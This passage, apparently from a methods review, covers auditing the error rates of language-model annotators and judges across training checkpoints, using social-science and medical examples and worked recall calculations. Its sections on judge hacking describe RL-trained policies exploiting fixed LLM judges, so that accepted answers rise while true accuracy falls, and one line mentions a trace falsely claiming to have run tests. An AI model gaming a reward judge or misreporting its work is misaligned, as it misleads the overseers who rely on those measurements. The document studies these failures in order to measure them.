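For most of the judges, recall hardly changed but the false-positive rate rose sharply. Llama's recall also fell. Keeping an annotator out of the reward therefore does not keep its measurements accurate if another model with similar weaknesses supplies the reward.

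A control run is more relevant to most behaviour studies because it rewarded answers that matched the known solution. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, while the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy changed by less than 1 point. This is evidence that a judge's error can stay stable when the judge is not part of the reward and training rewards correct answers. But the training was short and changed accuracy only slightly, and a stable gap could hide changes in recall and the false-positive rate that cancel out.

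The same training recipe can also produce different error trends. When Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs but did not rise in the other two. So a judge's error measured during one run may not apply to a repeat with a different random seed.

### Error by training step

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. A separate fixed judge read each solution and supplied the reward. The table shows the results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) with five of the judges tested.

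| Judge | False-positive rate, start → steps 101–150 | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | True accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% → 99% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% → 86% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% → 47% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% → 76% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

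The false-positive rates come from samples drawn during training, and the other two columns come from 200 separate test problems, so the columns do not exactly satisfy the equation for the flagged rate. Even so, with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, a plot of accepted answers would show steady improvement to 100% while accuracy fell by almost three quarters.

The false-positive rate could also rise very quickly. With the two smallest Qwen judges, it rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 19 and 26 steps. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, three of four runs ended after 150 steps or more without reaching that point. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start generally ended with less error, but size alone predicted error poorly across model families, as the last three rows show.

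The reference labels also contained errors. A check of 300 answers that the software had marked wrong but the judges had accepted found that the software had misread 5.7% of them. Most of these errors occurred when the larger policy was paired with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, so errors in the reference labels can also vary between conditions.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined. Agreement between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. When a second player criticised each solution before the judge decided, agreement stayed stable for much longer.

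Kenton and colleagues measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which for yes-or-no labels equals:

MCC = J √[θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))]

Here θ is the share of correct answers and p is the share that the judge accepts. MCC is zero when J is zero, but it also depends on θ. For example, a judge with a constant recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% has an MCC of 0.61 when half the answers are correct and 0.49 when 90% are. A falling MCC alone therefore cannot show that the judge's two error rates changed, or what they are. In this experiment, the fact that reward rose while accuracy fell is stronger evidence that the error rates changed.

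As the judged model trained, the judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge's weights and instructions had not changed. A fixed annotator may therefore examine later outputs less thoroughly than earlier ones because of their form, not only because the mix of cases has changed.

All of these judges decided whether an answer was correct, not whether a trace contained verification or backtracking. Studies of models that monitor reasoning come closer to the annotator's task. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), for example, uses three fixed models to read the reasoning of other models before and after training. Comparing these two points can show an overall change in the monitors' performance, but not whether the change was gradual or whether it reversed along the way.

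### When judge error changes few decisions

A judge with a large error rate can still lead to a correct conclusion about progress. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that learn to put objects in a basket. In each generation, a classifier selects the attempts it labels successful, the policy trains on them, and the classifier helps decide whether the new policy should replace the old one. Unlike the fixed judges above, this classifier also retrains on its own labels.

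In one generation the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures, in which the robot held the object at the edge of the basket. Across the runs, its false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 23% in the first generation and from 0% to 100% in the last. Yet when Huang and colleagues replaced its labels with the true outcomes of the same attempts, only 6 of 45 decisions changed. Using an independent judge's larger evaluation budget changed 8, so the amount of evidence mattered about as much as label accuracy. Freezing the classifier before training would have changed 7 of 114 decisions, and no run would have kept a different policy.

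Each decision depended only on whether the new policy was better than the old one. The improvements that the independent judge confirmed averaged 14.7 points of success, which left considerable room for error.

Smaller improvements were easier to miss. In a driving simulation, 11 new policies improved on the starting policy by 0.029 to 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. An independent test using the simulator's true scores accepted all 11, but the learned judge inside the training loop accepted only one. In a separate set of driving runs, the learned judge made the opposite mistake three times, keeping a worse policy.

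In driving, wrong decisions came from testing too narrow a sample of situations as well as from judge error. In another set of runs, even error-free scoring of the training loop's own test scenes would have approved 8 of 15 new policies, although all 15 performed worse in a city they had not trained on. Correcting the annotator would not prevent such approvals.

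## How uneven annotation error has changed findings in social science

Social scientists often use language models to label texts and then compare the labels between groups, such as patients on different drugs or speakers in different decades. These groups are like training checkpoints because the comparison can be wrong if the annotator's error rates differ between them. Many of these studies have human labels for the same texts, so researchers can run the analysis with both sets of labels and see whether the conclusion changes.

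### More accurate annotators, worse estimates

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a safety study of a new antibiotic. Each of 10,000 patients receives either the new drug or a standard one, and an annotator decides whether the patient's notes mention an adverse reaction. The chance of a reaction depends on the drug, X₁ (1 for the new drug, 0 for the standard one), and on a second variable, X₂, such as time in hospital:

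logit P(reaction) = −1 + X₁ + X₂

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so the true coefficient of 1.0 on X₁ means the new drug multiplies the odds of a reaction by about 2.7. Yang and Wang then estimated this coefficient from the labels of three artificial annotators.

| Labels | Errors | Accuracy | Flagged, new drug | Flagged, standard drug | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | None | 100% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 1.0 |
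| Annotator 1 | Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 50.0% | 36.2% | 0.62 |
| Annotator 2 | Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% to the standard one | 93.6% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0.37 |
| Annotator 3 | Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% to the standard one | 93.8% | 48.5% | 21.2% | 1.43 |

The flagged rates are calculated from the simulation's design. The same calculation gives annotator 3 an accuracy of about 94.7%, slightly above the reported figure, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

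Annotator 1 makes the most mistakes, about 1,500 in 10,000 labels. But its recall is 85% and its false-positive rate is 15% in both groups, so J is 0.7 and the true difference of about 20 percentage points shrinks to 14. Annotator 2 makes only about 640 mistakes, but nearly all are missed reactions to the new drug, which lower the measured rate for that group and reduce the difference to 7.5 points. In the earlier decomposition, the recall term subtracts 12 points from a behaviour term of 19.5.

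Annotator 3 misses reactions mainly in the other group, which raises the estimated difference to 27 points. This estimate is only a little further from the truth than annotator 1's, but it is too high. Apart from sampling noise, constant error with a positive J cannot produce an overestimate. Accuracy does not distinguish annotators 2 and 3 because it ignores which group the mistakes occur in. If the two groups were an early and a late checkpoint, annotator 2's labels would show a rise from 30% to 37.5%, and annotator 3's a rise from 21% to 48.5%.

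Annotation errors that average out to zero across a sample can still distort comparisons within it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of an annotator that scores one half of a sample δ/2 too high and the other half δ/2 too low. The overall average is correct, but the difference between the halves is wrong by δ. Similarly, an annotator that reported the rate of verification as 3 points too low early in training and 3 points too high later would get the rate for the whole run right but exaggerate the rise by 6 points.

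Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found a model whose annotation errors cancelled out. Zephyr, which has 7 billion parameters, labelled 43.0% of a set of 500 tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the human labels, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. With the same error rates, it would flag about 33% of a set in which only 20% were hateful. Two other models of similar size flagged 75.2% and 70.6% of the original 500 tweets.

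### A literacy trial and Russian television

Yang and Wang also repeated two published analyses with labels from eight language models. The first was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. The programme's effect on social studies essays was 0.44 when trained people scored them, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when the models did.

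All eight models gave a positive and statistically significant effect, so any of them would have supported the original conclusion that the programme helped. The size of the effect was much less certain, as the largest model-based estimate was 84% above the smallest. For science essays, the estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.22.

Random error could explain part of the shrinkage. If a model's scores were the human scores plus random error, an effect measured in standard deviations would shrink roughly in proportion to the correlation between the two sets of scores. Gemma-3-27B's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, which would reduce the effect from 0.44 to about 0.29, but its estimate was 0.35, the highest of the eight. With random error alone, the largest effect would have come from gpt-oss-120B, which had the highest correlation, 0.73. Its effect was smaller than Gemma's.

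Yang and Wang suggest that a model's scores could agree well with human scores on average but be too low for essays from the treatment group. That would explain the pattern, but they do not report errors separately for the two groups, so the trial is only indirect evidence that the error differed between them.

The discrepancy was more serious in the second analysis. A 2019 study of Russia's largest state-owned television network tested whether it credited officials with good economic news and blamed bad news on outside forces. Paid online workers labelled whether each item was attributed to Russian officials. The probability of attribution to officials was about 0.24 higher for good news than for bad. Labels from some models, including gpt-oss-120B, reproduced this result, but labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed it, with bad news attributed to officials more often than good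 news.

Gemma had come closest to the human result in the literacy trial, so good performance on one labelling task is a poor guide to performance on another. On the television reports, Gemma and gpt-oss-120B disagreed about half of the items. If the workers' labels were correct and Gemma did better than chance, constant error could not explain a clear reversal, so Gemma's error rates must have differed between good and bad news.

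### When the human labels are also uncertain

The workers' labels may have been wrong. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that researchers should not assume that a model is wrong whenever it disagrees with human labels. They took labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and gave the same instructions to 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 paid online workers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa.

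In the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28 and those models scored 0.29 to 0.44. The online workers agreed with the students less than the models did. This result weakens the case for treating the Russian study's labels as the truth, although that study was not among the 14.

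Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a similar gap for instructions on coding how politicians claim credit after European summits. Coders who had trained together reached an alpha of 0.78, whereas independent coders using only the published instructions reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some difficult cases in discussion without writing down the rules.

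These findings do not show that model errors are even across groups, because Nakamura and colleagues compared average agreement within each task. Two annotators can have the same average while making their mistakes in different groups, as annotators 2 and 3 did in the simulation. Borderline cases can also create a trend even when no label is definitely wrong. Suppose 30% of traces contain clear verification at both checkpoints, but borderline cases grow from 10% to 30% of traces. Two annotators may both follow the written definition, yet one that accepts borderline cases will report a rise from 40% to 60%, while one that rejects them will report 30% at both checkpoints.

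### How often conclusions change

Two re-analyses are too few to show how common such changes are. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to label data for 37 tasks from 21 studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. The most common error was to miss a difference that the human labels showed.

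Baumann and colleagues defined a wrong conclusion mainly by statistical significance. If the human labels gave a p-value just below 0.05 and the model labels gave one just above it, the model's conclusion counted as wrong even if the two estimates were similar. For results near that threshold, the error rate approached 70%. Constant error also causes missed differences by shrinking them. The 31% therefore measures how often model labels change a conclusion, not how often differential error is responsible.

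Better annotation reduced the risk less than one might expect. The nature of the task accounted for 21% of the explained variation in risk, the annotator's performance on the task for 8%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 1%. The risk was about 5% for detecting humour but, with some models, over 65% for identifying ideology or the framing of an issue.

### Errors linked to refugee status and a child's gender

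*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) was an early direct test of whether a model's errors differed between groups. It used 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labelled 789 of the interviews. ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 then labelled the same material for 19 themes. The study subtracted the human labels from the model labels and tested whether the resulting errors were related to the interviewee's characteristics.

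For many themes, ChatGPT's annotation errors differed between groups of parents. One theme was low ambition for a child's education. In the human labels, it was significantly more common among refugees than among hosts, and there was no significant difference between parents whose eldest child was a boy and those whose eldest was a girl. In ChatGPT's labels, it was slightly less common among refugees, though not significantly, and significantly more common among parents whose eldest was a boy.

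ChatGPT's labels were 90.9% accurate on average, but most themes were rare, and all three models applied most of them too often. Secular hopes were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the human labels and about 3 times as common in ChatGPT's. When Ashwin and colleagues instead trained small classifiers on the sociologists' labels, their errors were related to personal characteristics for only one of the 19 themes, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

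The models are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current annotators. Translation may also have contributed to the errors. The models read machine translations into English, and interviews in Rohingya had already been translated into Bengali. If refugees spoke Rohingya more often than their hosts did, the quality of the text differed between the two groups.

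### Checking errors by decade before reading a trend

Studies of historical texts are more like training curves because their groups are ordered by time. For example, *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz et al., 2025) found that systematic model errors could distort long-term trends, and corrected for those errors statistically.

Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026), in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, checked for such errors before interpreting their results. They studied how Americans have used three constructions with the verb "consider" since the 1820s: "consider him intelligent", "consider him to be intelligent" and "consider him as intelligent". GPT-5 first picked out the 44,527 of 99,406 sentences that used the verb to express a judgement, then sorted them by construction.

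For each step, the researchers checked a random sample spread across 20 decades and five kinds of writing, such as fiction and newspapers. They found 14 errors in 1,454 lines for the first step and 12 in 1,428 for the second. The first sample included lines that GPT-5 had rejected, so it can be used to estimate both recall, which was 99.5% (637 of 640), and the false-positive rate, which was 1.4% (11 of 814).

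The errors did not cluster in any period. Correcting all the errors in the second sample would change each form's share by at most 0.11 percentage points. That figure combines all the decades, so errors in opposite directions could partly cancel, but there were too few to matter much. The 12 errors fell in eight decades, so no decade had more than five, or about 7% of an average decade's 71 lines. The trend was far larger, since the form with "as" was about as common as the shortest form in the 1820s but had become marginal by the 2010s in almost every kind of writing except academic prose.

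The check was less sensitive to small changes. A decade with no errors in 71 lines could still have an error rate of about 4%, and each combination of decade and kind of writing averaged only about 17 lines. A researcher tracking a behaviour that rises from 2% to 4% of traces would need to check many more examples.

### From groups and decades to checkpoints

The annotation task in the corpus study was also easier. GPT-5 could often identify the form from the presence of "as" or "to be", whereas a check or a change of approach has no fixed wording. In every decade, each excerpt contained only 15 words on either side of the verb, so longer documents could not give GPT-5 more chances to make a mistake, as longer traces can.

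Checkpoints are easier to compare than social groups in one respect, because researchers can give every checkpoint the same problems. This removes most differences in subject matter and may make the annotator's error rates more similar across checkpoints. Refugees and their hosts, by contrast, talk about different lives, and good and bad economic news concern different events.

American English changes through millions of writers, who adopt new habits at different times, but all the traces at a checkpoint come from one model. If training teaches that model to end every solution with "I have verified this", the phrase can spread to nearly all its traces within a single run. Any annotation error it causes would then affect the whole checkpoint.

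The same arithmetic applies to training checkpoints, but none of the texts in these studies came from a model under training, so we can't use the size of the annotation errors in them to estimate the size of errors across checkpoints.

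## Auditing an annotator checkpoint by checkpoint

In an audit, researchers measure the annotator's error rates on traces from the training run itself. Kotte recommends checking an annotator's errors class by class on a human-labelled sample instead of relying on average accuracy. To validate a trend, researchers need to do this at several checkpoints.

### The procedure

The traces that both people and the annotator label form the calibration set. An audit could go as follows:

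1. Write down the definition of the behaviour, including how to treat borderline cases, and try it on a few traces.
2. Run one fixed version of the annotator on the traces from every checkpoint in the comparison.
3. At each checkpoint, draw one random sample of flagged traces and another of unflagged traces.
4. Remove the checkpoint number and the annotator's label, then shuffle all the samples together.
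5. Have two people label each trace independently, and a third settle any disagreement.
6. Weight each labelled trace by the number of traces it represents. If the sample includes 100 of 900 unflagged traces, each counts as nine.
7. Estimate recall and the false-positive rate at each checkpoint, with an interval for the change in each.

The written definition is worth careful work. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drafted a guidebook for labelling DeepSeek-R1's solutions to school mathematics problems. Two of them tried it on five solutions each and revised it, and then three trained people labelled the rest. Including the guidebook in the prompt also raised the accuracy of the model annotator, GPT-4.1, on whole paragraphs from 44% to 74%.

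### One checkpoint worked through

Suppose the annotator flags 100 of 1,000 traces at one checkpoint. People read all 100 and confirm 70. They also read a random 100 of the 900 unflagged traces and find 3 real cases, which implies about 27 missed cases among the 900. This gives three estimates:

- The true rate is (70 + 27) / 1,000, or 9.7%.
- Recall is 70 / 97, or about 0.72.
- The false-positive rate is 30 / 903, or 3.3%.

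The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three traces. A 95% interval for 3 in 100 extends from about 0.6% to 8.5%, or 6 to 77 missed cases, so recall could be between about 0.48 and 0.93. This uncertainty hardly affects the false-positive rate, which stays between 3.2% and 3.5% for these 1,000 traces.

| Real cases among the 100 unflagged traces | Estimated missed cases | Estimated recall |
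|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 36 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.61 |

Changing the label of one unflagged trace moves estimated recall by 5 to 11 percentage points. Small samples also tend to overstate recall. If 3% of unflagged traces contain the behaviour, a sample of 20 will contain no real cases more than half the time, and in those cases estimated recall will be 100%.

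Lawyers have the same problem when they search huge collections for documents relevant to a case and want to know how many they missed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compared ways of calculating the uncertainty in recall. The usual normal approximation performed poorly when missed documents were rare, and in one evaluation its upper limit for recall was 107%. If the sample of unflagged documents contains no relevant ones, a simple version of this approximation gives a recall of 100% with no uncertainty.

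Webber recommends a simulation instead. The researcher uses separate beta-binomial probability distributions for the number of real cases in the flagged and unflagged groups, with both prior parameters set to 0.5. The researcher then draws many pairs of values, calculates recall for each pair and takes the middle 95% of the results. For the checkpoint above, this gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

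Subtracting one checkpoint's simulated values from another's gives an interval for the change in recall. If the interval runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 30, the audit has neither detected a change nor shown that recall was constant.

### Why flagged traces are not enough

People who read only flagged traces can estimate precision but not recall. In the worked example, they would have confirmed the same 70 cases whether the annotator had missed none or 500.

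Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when a test result affects who receives the more reliable examination used to check it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only people with biopsies gives a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%. Applying the cancer rate among biopsied people in each group to the whole group lowers the estimated sensitivity to 57%.

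Without the weighting in step 6, the audit would go wrong in the same way. The labelled traces include 70 real cases that the annotator flagged and 3 that it missed, so unweighted recall would be 96% instead of 72%. The unweighted false-positive rate would be 24% instead of 3.3%. An unweighted audit can also create a false trend in recall. If people read 300 unflagged traces from an identical later checkpoint and found 9 real cases, unweighted recall would drop to 89%.

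Even with weighting, the estimate is unstable when the sample contains very few missed cases. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 people with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%.

*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Some studies of language models also check only what the annotator found. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a model detected shifts between ethical frameworks and people judged whether those shifts were justified. Of their 90 judgements, 94.4% were favourable.

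Having people check the flagged traces and another language model check the rest is also risky. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. The second model may overlook the same cases as the annotator, and the audit would then count those cases as true negatives.

### How many traces to label

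Suppose researchers want to tell a recall of r₁ at one checkpoint from r₂ at another. With a two-sided 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of real cases they need at each checkpoint is approximately:

n = [1.96√(2r̄(1 − r̄)) + 0.84√(r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂))]² / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r̄ is the average of the two recalls. Dividing n by the true rate gives the number of randomly chosen traces that people would have to read.

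| Recalls to distinguish | Real cases per checkpoint | Random traces if the true rate is 5% | Random traces if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 32 | 640 | 160 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 82 | 1,640 | 410 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 294 | 5,880 | 1,470 |

These figures apply only to independent traces, so researchers who draw several responses to each problem need more traces. The 20 traces that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's volunteers labelled would be far too few for any of these comparisons. Few research groups could label 1,640 traces at each of 20 checkpoints, so a practical audit might cover only the first, middle and last. That audit would miss an error that appeared and disappeared between two of the audited checkpoints.

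Sampling flagged and unflagged traces separately reduces the work only moderately when the behaviour is rare. With a true rate of 5%, recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 2%, the best mix needs about 1,300 traces, of which only about 110 are flagged, to match the precision of 1,640 random ones. The rest are unflagged traces, checked to find missed cases, which make up only 1.6% of them. In simulations of large document searches, Webber found that a 20:80 split between flagged and unflagged items came close to the narrowest interval for recall under a range of conditions.

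It helps more to look for missed cases where they are likely to be. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses a classifier to divide comments into groups before estimating the recall of a keyword filter. An audit could use a second annotator in the same way. Suppose the second annotator flags 50 of the 900 traces left unflagged in the earlier example. People read all 50 and find 20 real cases, then read 100 of the other 850 and find one. The estimate of recall is still about 0.71, but the 50 extra labels narrow the range from 0.48–0.93 to about 0.51–0.78.

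### Why a pooled check can mislead

Researchers can miss a false trend, even with a large calibration set, if they combine the results from all checkpoints. In the invented example below, the share of traces that contain verification is 30% both early and late in training.

| | Early | Late | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Real cases | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Correctly flagged | 42 | 54 | 96 |
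| Wrongly flagged | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Flagged rate | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Recall | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 13% | 9% |

The combined flagged rate exactly matches the true rate, and accuracy is the same at both checkpoints, but the plot would still show verification rising by half. The problem is visible only in each checkpoint's recall and false-positive rate.

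In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), similar totals hid disagreements about particular kinds of behaviour. A person marked 131 behaviours in 56 steps taken by AI agents, and GPT-OSS-120B marked 140. But the person marked planning in 11 steps and the model in 22, while the person marked use of memory in 13 steps and the model in none. The comparison was across kinds of behaviour rather than checkpoints, and with one human labeller and eight traces, it doesn't establish who was right.

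*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used several of the steps above. The three researchers trained 11 models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4.1 mini score how harmful the models' responses were. They then rated 150 responses themselves without seeing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 compared with 0.81).

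On a five-point scale, the judge's scores averaged 0.4 points below the human scores in therapy conversations and 0.8 points below in requests for advice, but nearly matched them on political questions. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a constant offset cancels out in their main measure, the difference in harm between two types of user. However, 142 of the 150 responses were to one type of user, and the researchers combined responses from all stages of training. The offset varied with the kind of conversation, so it may also have varied with the training step.

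The study by Li and colleagues covers behaviours closer to those in most training plots. On a test set of labelled sentences, their results imply that GPT-4.1 had a recall of about 91% for verification and a false-positive rate of about 12%. It labelled 28% of sentences as verification, whereas people labelled 20%. The false-positive rate was highest on sentences of analysis (about 19%) and calculation (about 15%), and much lower on those restating the question (about 4%). If training changed the proportions of these sentences, the overall false-positive rate would change too. But these figures come from one finished model and describe individual sentences, so they cannot replace an audit of whole traces at each checkpoint.

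### Protecting the human labels

People who see the annotator's answer tend to adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to tag quotations from community discussions. Seeing GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against tags from people working alone and 0.79 against tags from people who had seen its suggestions. With the suggestions, one rare tag, for basing decisions on data, went from 4 of 200 quotations to 19.

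Results for reasoning traces are consistent with this. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a model to mark how the steps of a trace relate to each other. The model's F1 score was 0.65 against independent human labels and 0.87 against labels that people made by editing its output. The two comparisons used different traces, which may explain some of the gap.

Shuffling the checkpoints also guards against annotators changing their standards as a behaviour becomes more common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people missed fewer positive cases and raised more false alarms as positive cases became more common. If people labelled one checkpoint at a time, a real increase in a behaviour could make them more willing to report it, and their labels would exaggerate the rise. Majority voting did not always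 help. In one experiment where 10% of the items were positive, individuals missed more than half of the positive cases, and larger groups did no better.

Labellers can also tire or lose interest. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 images, and identifies 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves. That is under 1% of the workers, but one such person could badly affect an audit with only two or three labellers. Labelling the items in random order would at least spread the extra mistakes about equally across checkpoints.

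*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) is a good example of how to label items twice. Two people labelled each item independently, the pairs rotated between batches, and a third person who had not seen the item settled disagreements. None of them saw the experimental condition or the model's output. In a checkpoint audit, annotators may still be able to tell from the writing roughly when in training a trace was produced, and the style can influence their labels, as the experiments on assertive writing showed.

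For rare behaviours, *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) recommends checking positive agreement as well as overall agreement. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared positives divided by the total number of positive labels from both annotators. If two people each find the behaviour in 20 of 1,000 traces, and only 10 of those traces are the same, they agree on 98% of all traces but their positive agreement is 50%.

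When human labellers disagree, settling on one label can hide how much the result depends on that choice. In the worked example, if one labeller found 2 real cases among the 100 unflagged traces and another found 5, recall would be 0.80 using the first labeller's count and 0.61 using the second's. Researchers should repeat the analysis with each person's labels, and with borderline cases counted first as present and then as absent. If disagreement increases during training, the behaviour may have become harder to define, which a larger sample won't fix.

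### Cheaper tests

Several tests need fewer human labels than a full audit. They can expose a particular weakness, but none measures recall across the full range of real cases at a checkpoint.

One way to audit an annotator is to have a language model rewrite early traces in the style of a late checkpoint, then have the annotator label both versions. Suppose that after the rewrite it misses 20 real cases it had flagged before, and flags 5 it had missed. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 4 times in 1,000. The rewrite may have changed the behaviour, for instance by cutting a check to make the text shorter, so people need to label the rewritten traces too. A second rewrite that keeps the original style can show how much the rewriting itself matters. This test checks the effect of the text's form, but not of changes in the mix of cases.

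A simpler version adds one irrelevant line. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding a statement that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points. For reasoning traces, the line could be "Let me double-check", with no check after it.

If training changes the language of the traces, researchers can translate labelled English traces and see whether the annotator's labels change. As a control, they can translate the traces back into English. If a label is still different after the round trip, the translation may have caused the change, not the language. Translators also tend to tidy up text, so a fluent Chinese translation may be much easier to annotate than a real trace that switches between Chinese and English mid-sentence.

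Researchers can plant a check in a trace that has none and see whether the annotator finds it. They first need to confirm that the planted behaviour is there. *TRACE* (2026) plants failures in records of people and AI systems working together, and uses an automatic validator to verify that they are present. If the planted failure is a broken constraint, for example, the record must contain a step that breaks it.

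Planted checks may be too easy to detect because people tend to write them clearly. The first test of the robot judge failed in a similar way because it included only hovers high enough for the camera to see. Copying terse or silent checks from real traces would make the test harder, but it would not show how common such checks are at each checkpoint.

**Comparing annotators.** An annotator from a different company may have different weaknesses, so the traces on which two annotators disagree are good candidates for human labelling. Eshuijs and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 3,300 responses. The two models' harm scores were within one point of each other on a ten-point scale for 82% of responses, but their scores for how well the response did its intended task were that close for only 16%. High agreement on one label is therefore weak evidence of high agreement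 on another.

Annotators can also share errors. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with people working alone (0.47 and 0.44). The gap between two annotators can widen even when neither has changed. Suppose one has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, and the other 0.6 and 0.05. If the true rate rises from 10% to 50%, the gap between the shares they flag grows from 7.5 to 17.5 points, because they differ in Youden's J (recall minus false-positive rate).

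Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a label was wrong from the annotator's explanation for it (*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*). On transcripts of mathematics lessons, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.83. Explanations for wrong labels contained more words like "might" and "could". The researchers asked for an explanation only when the annotator had found a teaching technique, so this method can detect false positives but not missed cases.

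When a model uses tools, the surrounding software can record every call and error message. If researchers also have the annotator label these events, they can compare its labels with the log to calculate its recall and false-positive rate on thousands of traces at every checkpoint, without human labels. The log must be complete, and the annotator's definition of each event must match what the log records. For example, researchers must decide whether a malformed command that never ran counts as a call.

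A fall in recall for logged events would be a clear warning that the annotator was less reliable on later traces. Stable recall would be weaker evidence that it was still reliable, because tool calls have a fixed format that makes them easier to recognize than a change of approach. Researchers can use a log to confirm that the model ran a program, but not whether it did so to check an answer. If a trace includes the false claim "I ran the tests" and the log contains no such call, researchers also get a difficult negative example without having to invent one.

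### Renewing the calibration set

An audit of the first 500 training steps does not cover step 1,000, because by then the model may write checks in a form missing from the calibration set. Each new stage of the audit needs its own random sample. Researchers should also keep the old traces and rerun the annotator on them. Since those traces are fixed, a change in their labels would point to a change in the annotator or its settings, or to random variation between runs.

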